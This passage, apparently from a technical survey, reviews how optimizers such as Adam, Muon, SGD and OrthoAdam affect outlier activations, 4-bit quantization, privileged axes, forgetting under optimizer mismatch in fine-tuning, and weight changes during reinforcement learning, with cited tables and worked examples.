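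Elhage and colleagues tentatively blamed Adam because it was the strongest basis-dependent operation they hadn't ruled out, but they hadn't trained a model with any other optimizer.

### Changing the optimizer

A small model is enough to compare Adam with SGD. When Adam trained a transformer with 12 million weights on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100. With SGD and momentum, it stayed at about 0 throughout. Both runs reached the same loss, but SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, which gave outliers far more time to form.

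In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared more optimizers on a GPT-2 with 130 million weights and a single-scale RMSNorm. They trained with SGD for eight times as many steps as with the others.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
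| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

The second moment seems to be the main cause of the outliers, with momentum adding to its effect. RMSProp produces outliers even without momentum, while SGD with momentum, which has no second moment, produces almost none.

SGD also lacks Adam's adaptive step sizes, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the axes matter. Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, which keeps the adaptive step sizes but applies them along axes unrelated to those of the stored weights. It runs Adam on rotated gradients, as Maes and colleagues did, with a separate fixed random rotation for each parameter. This removed the outliers and barely changed the perplexity.

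### Where OrthoAdam needs help

All the models in that table also had a modified attention function. Ordinary attention weights come from a softmax and sum to 1, so a head must attend to something even when its output isn't useful. In many heads, the first token receives this leftover attention and becomes an *attention sink*. Kaul and colleagues add 1 to the softmax denominator, so a head can attend to almost nothing.

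They tested both changes separately on two architectures with 130 million weights. The table gives the kurtosis.

| Softmax | Optimizer | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, later tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Modified | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
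| Modified | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2 the effects are fairly separate, with the modified softmax mainly helping the first token and OrthoAdam mainly helping the others. In Llama 2, OrthoAdam had no effect unless the softmax was also modified. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outliers are unrelated, but the Llama 2 results don't fit this well.

An equivariant optimizer is not enough to predict a residual stream without privileged axes, because normalization also matters. In another set of runs with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, kurtosis was 3.0 with a single-scale RMSNorm, 381 with one scale per coordinate, and 188 with LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues had shown that Adam produces outliers even without per-coordinate scales. These runs show that such scales can also produce outliers when Adam's statistics don't follow the native axes.

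### Outliers and 4-bit models

Outliers became a practical problem because of quantization, which stores numbers with few bits to save memory. A simple 4-bit scheme uses the whole numbers from $-7$ to $7$ and scales them so that 7 stands for the largest absolute value. If that value is 3.5, neighboring storable values are 0.5 apart, but if an outlier raises it to 70, they are 10 apart and every number between $-5$ and $5$ is rounded to zero.

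Kaul and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with 1.4 billion weights in the ordinary way and again with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax. The activations' kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 on the first token and from 352 to 3.0 on later ones. Perplexity at full precision was almost the same, 13.4 for the ordinary model and 13.3 for the other. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised it by 3,564 in the ordinary model and by 0.2 in the other. Outlier activations make the weights harder to round accurately too, because the largest weights are those that act on the outlier coordinates.

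### Pretraining with Muon

Muon works the same way however a matrix's rows and columns are rotated, so it is a natural choice for avoiding outliers in larger runs. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines Muon with a single-scale normalization and a trainable square matrix next to each embedding layer. The matrix starts as a rotation, which lets Adam train the embeddings along axes that differ from the residual stream's.

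They trained six versions of a model with 1.4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The last two columns give average accuracy on ten benchmarks, before and after rounding weights, activations, and stored attention keys and values to 4 bits.

| Optimizer | Architecture changes | Excess kurtosis | Accuracy, full precision | Accuracy, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | none | 1,818.56 | 41.5% | 26.8% |
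| Muon for everything | none | 361.35 | 41.0% | 26.3% |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | none | 1,575.12 | 41.5% | 29.0% |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | embedding matrix | 703.23 | 40.0% | 30.4% |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | single-scale norm | 66.69 | 41.8% | 36.4% |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | both | 0.04 | 41.4% | 37.5% |

Excess kurtosis was nearly as high with Adam on only the embeddings as with Adam everywhere, as the symmetry argument predicts for such mixed runs. A model described as "trained with Muon" may therefore still have outliers in its residual stream.

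Two informative runs are missing. One would use Muon for all parameters and a single-scale norm, which would remove both sources of a privileged basis without the extra matrix. The other would use Adam with both architecture changes, which would show how much Muon contributes to the result in the last row. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) also cautions that the optimizer's contribution needs to be separated from the architecture's.

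Park and colleagues then trained the ordinary Adam version and the full combination on one trillion tokens. Excess kurtosis stayed low throughout training in the full-combination model. At 4 bits, that model averaged 35.7% on the benchmarks, compared with 26.5% for the Adam model. It still had attention sinks, so sinks can occur without outliers.

### When outliers fail to predict quantization errors

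In the table, the model trained entirely with Muon has much lower kurtosis than the one that used Adam for the embeddings, but it does worse at 4 bits. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, found a larger mismatch between outliers and 4-bit performance. They trained models to the same loss with six optimizers, then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. They measured outliers by the ratio of the largest activation to the median one. Muon's models had the lowest ratios and Shampoo's the highest. But at 1.5 billion weights, Shampoo's model averaged 63.9% on three benchmarks after rounding, AdamW's 62.5% and Muon's 47.8%. Kurtosis didn't predict performance after rounding either.

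They attribute this to each layer both adding new rounding error and passing on the error it receives. Outliers affect the new error, but the error passed on depends on how strongly the layers amplify small disturbances. In fine-tuning, *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found that the expected pattern held only loosely. Muon gave a lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four benchmarks and lost less accuracy at 4 bits on six of eight, though not always on the same ones.

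Shampoo's large outliers also contradict a simple prediction from symmetry, because Shampoo, like Muon, favors no particular basis for rows or columns. Vlassis and colleagues used RMSNorm, which normally has a scale per coordinate, so the network may have favored the coordinate axes. That wouldn't explain why Shampoo's outliers exceed AdamW's. Raising the learning rate also increased the ratio for every optimizer.

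### How Adam might enlarge single coordinates

No single update explains the outliers. Take a matrix that writes to the stream, with one token's gradient again equal to $\delta a^\top$. A signGD step changes the layer's output for that token by

$$-\eta\,\lVert a \rVert_1\, \mathrm{sign}(\delta)$$

This moves every stream coordinate by the same distance. The kurtosis of such a change is about 1, the lowest possible value.

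Many steps in a row can have the opposite effect. Suppose there are 100 weights, one per coordinate. The first has a gradient of 0.01 at every step, and each of the other 99 has a gradient that is randomly 1 or $-1$ at each step. After 10,000 steps of gradient descent, the first weight has moved by $100\,\eta$. The other weights' movements mostly cancel, so each ends up about $\sqrt{10{,}000}\,\eta = 100\,\eta$ from its start, about as far as the first.

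SignGD moves the first weight by the full $\eta$ at every step, $10{,}000\,\eta$ in total, while the others still end up about $100\,\eta$ from where they started. The first weight is now an outlier, having moved about 100 times as far as the others, and Adam has much the same effect.

If signGD instead works along axes that each mix all 100 weights evenly, the steady gradient along each axis is a tenth as large, or 0.001, against noise of size 1. The sign is therefore right only slightly more often than it is wrong. Over the whole run, the first weight moves by about $80\,\eta$ on average, which is no more than the noise moves any weight. The outlier disappears, as it does with OrthoAdam.

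The example assumes a coordinate with a small but steady gradient. It is still unclear whether training produces such coordinates, and how they would arise from random weights that favor no coordinate.

Attention sinks could supply part of the steady pressure. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences in which each character usually depends on the one before. After any of three trigger characters, however, the model must copy the character before the trigger. When the attention head had nothing to copy, it attended to the start token, whose contribution shrank towards zero. The less the start token contributed, the safer it was to attend to, and more attention shrank its contribution further.

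The start token's stream vector also became very long with Adam, but not with SGD. Its length grew linearly during training, both in the toy task and in OLMo, a language model with 7 billion weights. Steps of constant size would produce linear growth. However, rotations preserve length, so the mechanism that Guo and colleagues describe can explain why the vector is long but not why it is concentrated in a few coordinates.

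An explanation based on singular values has the same gap. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) decomposed the output of feed-forward layers in three vision models. For input $x$, neuron $i$ has the value $\sum_r \sigma_r u_{ir}\,(v_r \cdot x)$, where $r$ runs over the singular directions of the weight matrix. In the ninth layer of CLIP, the three strongest directions supplied 19% of the summed magnitude of these terms for the largest activation. In SigLIP2, which was trained much more, they supplied 99%, but in its first layer they supplied only 6%.

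Chavan and colleagues blame long training with AdamW, but the three models differ in more than training length, and none has a counterpart trained with another optimizer. A large $\sigma_r$ produces an outlier coordinate only if $u_r$ is concentrated on that coordinate. Feed-forward neurons already have a privileged basis because of the nonlinear function, so the measurements are weak evidence about the residual stream.

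Outliers may also be useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that a network uses them to rescale its other activations. Suppose 1,000 coordinates all have size 1 and one of them grows to 50. RMSNorm then divides by 1.87 instead of 1, which shrinks the other 999 to 53% of their former size. Adding a trained gate to the normalization gave a model with 24 billion weights another way to rescale. Its activations then stayed small throughout training, and rounding to 4 bits lowered benchmark performance by only 1.23 points.

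With a single-scale norm, a large component in any direction would shrink the rest equally well, so its usefulness alone doesn't explain why it would lie on an axis. If the norm has a separate scale for each coordinate, a large coordinate can shrink the others and then be scaled down itself. This may be why outliers came back under OrthoAdam when Kaul and colleagues restored the per-coordinate scales. If so, the accounts are compatible, because a large component somewhere helps the network, and either Adam or the per-coordinate scales place it on an axis.

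### Do the same axes recur in other models?

Outliers are an extreme form of a privileged basis. Ordinary coordinates could carry recognizable information without ever becoming large, and kurtosis would hardly register it. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested for this in 12 language models from six families. Their procedure compares a model's activations with a target, such as another model's activations on the same sentences:

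1. Match each coordinate of the target with the model's most strongly correlated coordinate, using one part of the sentences.
2. Measure the correlation of each matched pair on the remaining sentences, and average over all pairs.
3. Apply a random rotation to the model's activations and repeat both steps.
4. Search for the rotation that gives the highest score, and test it on sentences that the search didn't use.

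If the native axes were arbitrary, they would score no better than random ones. The matching allows any order of the coordinates, so two models don't need to number them the same way.

The average correlation between models was 0.27 along the native axes and 0.25 along random ones. The difference before rounding was 0.021, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.027, and it was positive in all 12 pairs. Two copies of Pythia with different random seeds had a higher correlation along the native axes, 0.30, but a similar drop along random ones.

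Rotation also lowered the scores for the other targets. For brain scans of people reading the sentences, the correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. de Varda and colleagues also compared coordinates with linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The native axes scored between 0.018 and 0.054 higher on average than the rotated ones, and they scored higher in 9 to 12 of the 12 models.

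The best rotation beat the native axes in every model and on every target, by a wide margin except on the brain data. The native axes are better than random ones but far from the best, and de Varda and colleagues call them *partially canonical*. Linear readouts of the linguistic features also concentrated their weights on fewer coordinates with the native axes than with random ones.

They compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points in training to see when this pattern emerges. Averaged over five model sizes, the gap between native and random axes was 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after 143,000 steps. Most of the increase came after step 30,000.

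The data don't separate Adam's contribution to this growth from the architecture's. Entrywise functions and per-coordinate scales may have little effect on random weights but still shape what the weights become during training. De Varda and colleagues mention one possible route that involves both the optimizer and the architecture. If a stream coordinate receives most of its input from a few feed-forward neurons, it may respond to the same features as those neurons, and Adam could encourage this by scaling the update to each output weight separately. They didn't test this or compare models that differ only in their optimizer.

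A direct test would be to train four models with a single-scale norm, two seeds using Adam and two using a rotation-equivariant optimizer for every weight that touches the stream. If the gap disappears only in the second pair, Adam caused it. If it remains in both pairs, the feed-forward neurons are the more likely source.

### Reading coordinates and forecasting new ones

The nonlinear function in a feed-forward layer acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to inspect single neurons whatever the optimizer. The evidence gives less reason to inspect single coordinates of the residual stream. In a typical model, a coordinate carries slightly more recognizable information than a random direction, but most of the structure lies along other directions.

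Any claim about a single stream coordinate therefore needs a rotated control. Suppose the best of 1,280 coordinates has a correlation of 0.30 with a feature. Repeating the search on randomly rotated activations shows how much of that correlation comes from picking the best of many candidates. If the best correlation after rotation is typically 0.28, the coordinate is hardly special, but if it is typically 0.05, the feature does line up with the axis.

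A coordinate's size is an even poorer guide to its meaning. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates are large whatever the input. They suspect that the optimizer causes this as a side effect and that these coordinates represent nothing in the text.

To forecast a new training run, we need to know which optimizer updates the embeddings and the matrices that write to the residual stream, and whether the normalization has a scale per coordinate. Outlier coordinates are likely if Adam updates any of these weights or if the normalization has per-coordinate scales. If all of these weights use an equivariant optimizer and the normalization has a single scale, there is no known reason for outlier coordinates to form, and features should settle along directions that depend on the data and the starting weights. Even then, Shampoo's results are a reason to measure kurtosis during the run.

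Even when outliers are likely, their positions can't be predicted before training. Standard initialization treats all stream coordinates alike, and Adam's behavior doesn't depend on how they are numbered, so each coordinate is equally likely to become an outlier. Once training has begun, the coordinates that are already large at an early checkpoint are the best candidates, because the outlier coordinates in the model with 12 million weights stood out more and more as training went on. An early checkpoint would show little of the weaker alignment that de Varda and colleagues measured, which grew mostly late in training.

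## Predicting what fine-tuning changes and what it preserves

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialized dataset. The pretraining optimizer has shaped the starting weights, so predictions about fine-tuning have to account for both optimizers. Using a different optimizer for fine-tuning than for pretraining is called optimizer mismatch. The team that trained Moonlight with Muon reported in 2025 that a mismatch gives worse results whether Muon is used for pretraining or for fine-tuning, and several groups measured the effect in 2026.

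### Comparing forgetting fairly

Forgetting means that fine-tuning makes a model worse at something it could do before. Researchers measure it by the rise in the model's loss on held-out pretraining text, or the drop in its scores on benchmarks unrelated to the new task.

At the end of pretraining, the gradient of the pretraining loss is close to zero, so a first-order approximation predicts almost no forgetting. Most forgetting comes from the second-order (curvature) term, which grows with the square of the update's size, so doubling a small update roughly doubles what the model learns but quadruples what it forgets. A high learning rate alone can therefore make an optimizer appear more prone to forgetting than it is.

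A fair comparison of forgetting across optimizers requires starting every run from the same model, trying many learning rates for each optimizer, and measuring forgetting at the same loss on the new task. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* does this by comparing each method's frontier, the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint of that method beats on both learning and forgetting.

The choice of learning rates can change which method appears to forget less. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* reproduced this result when it compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned best. When it included the whole range of rates, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less.

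### Fine-tuning Adam's models with Muon

In its main experiment, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* pretrained GPT-2 on web text twice, once with AdamW and once with Muon, and fine-tuned both models on mathematics, instructions and code. On all three tasks, each model had the best tradeoff between learning and forgetting when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot considerably more at the same loss. AdamW also gave the best tradeoff for mathematics fine-tuning on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, which was pretrained with AdamW.

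*Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in two small AdamW-pretrained models. At the same loss on the new data, Muon and its variants caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in a GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and 2.1 times as much in a Pythia with 70 million. The table gives the rise in GPT-2's loss on general web text.

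| New data | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 0.137 | 0.372 |
| Mathematics | 0.246 | 0.382 |
| Chat | 0.159 | 0.188 |
| Music | 0.106 | 0.115 |
| Average | 0.162 | 0.265 |

The average combines tasks with very different results. Muon forgot 2.7 times as much as AdamW on code but only 8% more on music. The code results also varied by about 0.07 between seeds. Geetika and colleagues say all runs started from the same model, but they list starting losses of 3.142 for AdamW and 3.144 for Muon, so the runs may already have differed before fine-tuning. The SGD runs forgot the least, but they started from a loss of 3.185, and the weaker starting model makes that result hard to compare.

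Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on mathematics and code with tuned learning rates. They then tested the models trained on mathematics on five commonsense benchmarks, where Llama 2 had averaged 63.5% before fine-tuning.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, Adam | 61.7% | 35.6% | 56.8% |
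| Full fine-tuning, Muon | 57.4% | 34.4% | 55.4% |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6% | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6% | 29.5% | 56.9% |

With full fine-tuning, Muon learned less mathematics than Adam and forgot more. It lost 8.1 points on the commonsense benchmarks, compared with 6.7 for Adam. A version of Muon that computes msign more accurately lost 9.4. Each row uses the learning rate that was best for the new task, so the table shows only one point on each method's tradeoff between learning and forgetting. A lower rate might have reduced Muon's forgetting, but it would probably have lowered its mathematics scores further.

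The gap also depends on the task. When Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on general instructions and tested its commonsense reasoning, it scored about 67.5% with either Adam or Muon.

### How far the weights move

On mathematics and code, full fine-tuning with Muon moved Llama 2's weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as far as Adam did, measured by cosine distance. This distance is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new weights, and for small angles it grows with the square of the angle. The angle was therefore only about 2.4 to 2.7 times as large with Muon as with Adam.

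Part of the difference comes from the learning rates. Qu and colleagues found that, with Muon's updates scaled to AdamW's typical size, Muon's best learning rate was five times Adam's on mathematics and code, but only 2.5 times Adam's on general instructions. Muon's cosine distance on general instructions was 0.65 to 0.75 times Adam's.

With LoRA, Muon moved the weights less than Adam on every task, but it caused slightly more forgetting when the training task was mathematics. How far the weights move is therefore a poor predictor of forgetting on its own. A small change along a direction that strongly affects performance on the old tasks can do more harm than a larger change in another direction.

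### From pretraining norms to forgetting

The proposed explanation for the mismatch starts with the different norms that Adam and Muon use to limit each step. SignGD, the usual stand-in for Adam, limits the step's largest entry, while Muon limits its largest singular value. Over a long pretraining run, these limits leave different patterns in the model.

The stable rank of a weight matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. It averaged 65.75 in the AdamW-trained GPT-2 and 114.72 in the Muon-trained one, as one would expect if Muon spreads its updates over many singular directions.

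The activations also differ. With AdamW, fewer coordinates carried most of the input to each layer. To check whether the norm causes this, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* also trained models with two less common optimizers. All the optimizers in this comparison, apart from Adam's running averages, limit the size of a matrix in the form

$$\lVert A \rVert_{\alpha,\beta} = \max_{x \ne 0} \frac{\lVert Ax \rVert_\beta}{\lVert x \rVert_\alpha}$$

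SignGD has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = \infty$, while Muon has $\alpha = \beta = 2$. Layer inputs were consistently sparser when $\alpha$ was 1.

Now suppose fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to a layer. For an input $x$ from the pretraining data, the layer's output changes by $\Delta W x$, and the explanation approximates forgetting by

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x \rVert_2^2$$

Suppose two input vectors each have 100 coordinates and Euclidean length 1. The first has one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the second has 100 entries of 0.1. If no entry of $\Delta W$ exceeds $\eta$ in magnitude, each output coordinate can change by at most $\eta$ times the sum of the input's absolute entries, which is $\eta$ for the sparse input and $10\eta$ for the spread-out one. If instead no singular value of $\Delta W$ exceeds $\eta$, the change in the whole output vector has length at most $\eta$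 for either input.

Adam's steps are therefore relatively safe in a model with sparse activations and riskier in one pretrained with Muon. The example doesn't explain why Muon should cause more forgetting than Adam in a model pretrained with Adam. The theorem in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* addresses that case, but it assumes that updates disturb the activations nearly as much as one of these norms permits. Its derivation also treats the layers separately, although Maes and colleagues found that much of the change in a GPT-2 weight's gradient comes from other layers.

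Qu and colleagues work out a simpler case exactly. A linear layer has to fit one new input $z$, where its output is off by $r$. Starting from the pretrained weights, the two optimizers converge to the corrections

$$\Delta_{\text{sign}} = \frac{r\,\mathrm{sign}(z)^\top}{\lVert z \rVert_1}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{r\,z^\top}{\lVert z \rVert_2^2}$$

Whether signGD or Muon causes less forgetting depends on the old data. With a single output, $r = 1$ and $z = (3, 1)$, signGD's correction is $(0.25, 0.25)$ and Muon's is $(0.3, 0.1)$, and both fix the error. On an old input $(1, -2)$, signGD changes the output by $-0.25$ and Muon changes it by $0.1$. On an old input $(1, -1)$, signGD leaves the output unchanged and Muon changes it by $0.2$.

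signGD's correction also depends on the axes. With axes rotated by 45 degrees, the correction is $(0.33, 0)$ in the original coordinates, which changes the output on $(1, -2)$ by 0.33. Muon's correction is the same in both sets of axes.

In this model, the pretrained weights affect only $r$, the size of the error, so two networks with the same error would get the same correction, whichever optimizer pretrained them. The example shows that signGD and Muon make a network forget different things, but it can't by itself explain why fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer helps. For that, the pretraining optimizer would have to affect forgetting through the old activations. Gradient descent also reaches Muon's correction here, because the gradient has only one singular direction, so the model can't explain why SGD and Muon cause different amounts of forgetting in real networks.

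Only part of this evidence concerns the coordinate basis. Activation sparsity depends on the choice of axes, but stable rank doesn't change under rotation. Replacing Adam with Muon changes both the role of the axes and the size of the step along each singular direction, so the mismatch experiments don't separate the effects of these two changes.

To test whether Adam forgets less because fine-tuning uses the same axes as pretraining, one could fine-tune an Adam-pretrained model with Adam along randomly rotated axes. If that run forgot as little as ordinary Adam at the same loss on the new task, the shared axes would not be the reason.

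### Mismatch or Muon itself

To tell whether the mismatch causes the extra forgetting or Muon is simply a disruptive way to fine-tune, one needs models pretrained with Muon as well as models pretrained with Adam. Qu and colleagues pretrained two versions of NanoChat, a model with 561 million weights, on about 11 billion tokens, one with Adam and one with Muon. They then fine-tuned each version with each optimizer on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table shows the final perplexity on WikiText-2 as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning.

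| Fine-tuning method | Muon-pretrained | Adam-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Full, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Full, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

Lower is better, and in the full fine-tuning rows the matching optimizer does better in both columns. Muon is 0.009 worse than Adam on the Adam-trained model and 0.023 better on the Muon-trained model. If we treat the effects of mismatch and optimizer as additive, mismatch makes results 0.016 worse on average, and Muon itself has a small advantage of 0.007. The best learning rate for Muon on the Muon-trained model was the highest one tried, so a wider search might have increased that advantage.

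A mismatch also lowered the best learning rate for each fine-tuning optimizer. Qu and colleagues take this as a sign that large updates do more damage to a mismatched model. These figures measure learning but not the loss on the original pretraining data. The GPT-2 frontiers in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* include that loss, and the matching optimizer did better there for the model pretrained with Muon as well.

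A much larger set of experiments supports only half of the rule. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 30 million to 600 million weights on two mathematics datasets, one instruction dataset and one music dataset. AdamW was consistently better than Muon on AdamW-pretrained models, but neither was consistently better on Muon-pretrained ones. We can therefore predict with some confidence that full fine-tuning with Muon will work less well than AdamW on an Adam-pretrained model. For a Muon-pretrained model, both optimizers are worth testing.

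### When LoRA reduces the mismatch

In NanoChat, LoRA narrowed the gap between fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer and switching to the other optimizer by 39% for the Muon-pretrained model and 78% for the Adam-pretrained model. In Llama 2, it removed the gap on mathematics. Across the language and vision tasks that Qu and colleagues combined, LoRA reduced Adam's lead over Muon by 0.72 percentage points (95% interval 0.41 to 1.04).

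Their explanation is that LoRA limits how much the fine-tuning optimizer can change. In the one-example model, suppose we freeze LoRA's matrix $A$ and train only $B$. With an inner dimension of 1, signGD and Muon find exactly the same correction. With an inner dimension of $r$, the mismatched optimizer needs an adapter at most $r$ times as large as the matching optimizer's, measured by the matching optimizer's norm.

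This predicts that the benefit should shrink as the inner dimension grows, which is what happened on mathematics. Muon matched or beat Adam at low and moderate dimensions but got worse at high ones, where Adam kept improving. On code, where the mismatch was mild, the two optimizers performed similarly at all dimensions.

At a fixed learning rate, forgetting with Muon first fell as the adapter's inner dimension grew, and it nearly matched forgetting with Adam at dimensions of 32 to 64. Above that range, forgetting increased with both optimizers, but faster with Muon. A very small adapter therefore doesn't always minimize forgetting.

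Unlike Adam, Muon is unaffected by rotations of an adapter's inner axes, but this symmetry is unlikely to explain why the gap between the two optimizers is smaller with LoRA, because LoRA helped with mismatches in both directions. Full fine-tuning with the matching optimizer can still give the best result overall, so these results don't contradict the finding that full fine-tuning has a better frontier than LoRA.

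### More pretraining data reverses the ranking

The matching rule concerns how to fine-tune a given model. Li and colleagues instead asked which pretraining optimizer produces the better starting model for fine-tuning. They compared nearly 600 pretraining runs on 150 million to 154 billion tokens of web text and about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. For each Muon-pretrained model, they used whichever fine-tuning optimizer worked better, so a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers can't account for the differences.

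When each optimizer used the settings that gave it the lowest pretraining loss, Muon always reached a lower loss than AdamW. With 60 million weights and 2.4 billion pretraining tokens, Muon's model also had the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting when fine-tuned on mathematics. With more pretraining data, the order reversed, and AdamW's model forgot less while learning at least as much. The same reversal appeared with the pretraining settings that gave the best result after fine-tuning.

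AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight in models with 30 million weights and at 10 tokens per weight in models with 600 million. Those ratios correspond to 9.6 billion and 6 billion total tokens, so the total changed much less than the ratio. The crossover point also depended on the fine-tuning dataset. Extending either pattern to models a thousand times larger would be risky because so few model sizes were tested.

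These results undermine the rule that the model with the lower pretraining loss is the better one to fine-tune. Using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning doesn't restore Muon's lead either. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* reports a milder version of this effect in GPT-2. Before fine-tuning, the model pretrained with Muon had a lower loss on all three new tasks. When each model was fine-tuned with the same optimizer used to pretrain it, Muon was clearly better on instructions and slightly better on code, but slightly worse on mathematics. Ruan and colleagues got better language models from Muon after instruction tuning. According to Li and colleagues, that result fits the early part of this pattern because Ruan and colleagues used relatively little pretraining data.

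To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues look at how easily a disturbance could change a correct prediction. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and they define the margin-to-spread ratio as

$$\rho = \frac{\text{correct score} - \text{average wrong score}}{\text{standard deviation of the wrong scores}}$$

If the correct token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is (10 − 2) / 2 = 4. The higher the ratio, the larger random changes must be to push a wrong token above the correct one. Models trained with Muon had a higher ratio than those trained with AdamW when there was little pretraining data, but a lower ratio when there was a lot.

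They prove a similar trend for a matrix trained for one step from zero to store random facts. As the number of facts per dimension grows, gradient descent's ratio overtakes Muon's and approaches $3\pi/8 \approx 1.18$ times Muon's. Gradient descent's ratio also overtook Muon's in simulations with 10,000 steps.

This theory concerns how much weight each optimizer gives to strong and weak singular directions. It doesn't involve the native axes, because neither gradient descent nor Muon depends on them. Gradient descent is only a rough substitute for AdamW, and fine-tuning doesn't change scores at random. The ratio is a plausible warning sign for forgetting, but its crossover may occur at a different amount of data than the crossover in fine-tuning.

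### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates answers, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after such training. Between 36% and 92% of the stored weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on given answers, left only 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

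Much of this apparent sparsity comes from rounding. The models store their weights in bfloat16, which has about two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring storable values are 0.00012 apart. Training keeps a more precise copy of each weight, but the stored value changes only after that copy has moved about half this distance. With steps of $10^{-6}$, that takes at least 61 steps in the same direction. A weight of 0.0001 can change after a single step, because storable values are much closer together there.

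When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. An unchanged weight therefore doesn't imply a gradient of zero.

The positions of the changes were still partly predictable. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that started from the same weights but were trained on different data with different methods. In one middle layer, the weights that changed in both of two runs made up 55% to 60% of those that changed in either, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% for random positions. The changes formed stripes along rows of the query, key and value matrices and along columns of the output matrix.

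Small weights changed more often than chance would predict, as the rounding threshold implies. A row with many small weights could produce a stripe for this reason alone. The principal weights, which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the matrix, changed less often than chance would predict. In a separate test with a model of 1.5 billion weights, training only the principal weights worked worst. Training about 70% of the weights, chosen to favor small and non-principal ones, closely followed the full run.

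Reinforcement learning also barely changed the strongest singular directions and their singular values, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. This held for a pair of models with similar mathematics scores, so the difference isn't only that one had learned less. Rotating the weights wouldn't affect this comparison, but it would change the maps of changed and principal weights, which depend on the axes in which the model stores its weights.

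### Reinforcement learning with SGD

AdamW could help spread these changes over many weights, because dividing by the second moment enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the optimizer. The table shows the results for Qwen3 with 8 billion weights after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The effective rank here is based on how many singular values make up 99% of the change's energy.

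| Optimizer | Weights changed | Effective rank of the change | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 8.70% | 88.5 | 69.5% |
| RMSProp | 13.53% | 85.0 | 71.1% |
| SGD with momentum | 0.01% | 25.9 | 67.3% |
| SGD | 0.01% | 26.1 | 70.0% |

RMSProp resembles AdamW, and SGD with momentum resembles SGD, so the second moment causes the difference and momentum contributes little. SGD also scored close to AdamW with a smaller Qwen3 and with Llama 3.1. Small differences in score mean little, since the average includes two 30-question competitions, where one question is worth 3.3 points.

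The 0.01% figure may understate how many weights SGD changed. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than $10^{-5}$, which misses small changes to small weights. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues recommend a threshold relative to the weight's own size. The difference between the optimizers is too large for the threshold to explain easily, but SGD may still have learned by changing more than 0.01% of the weights.

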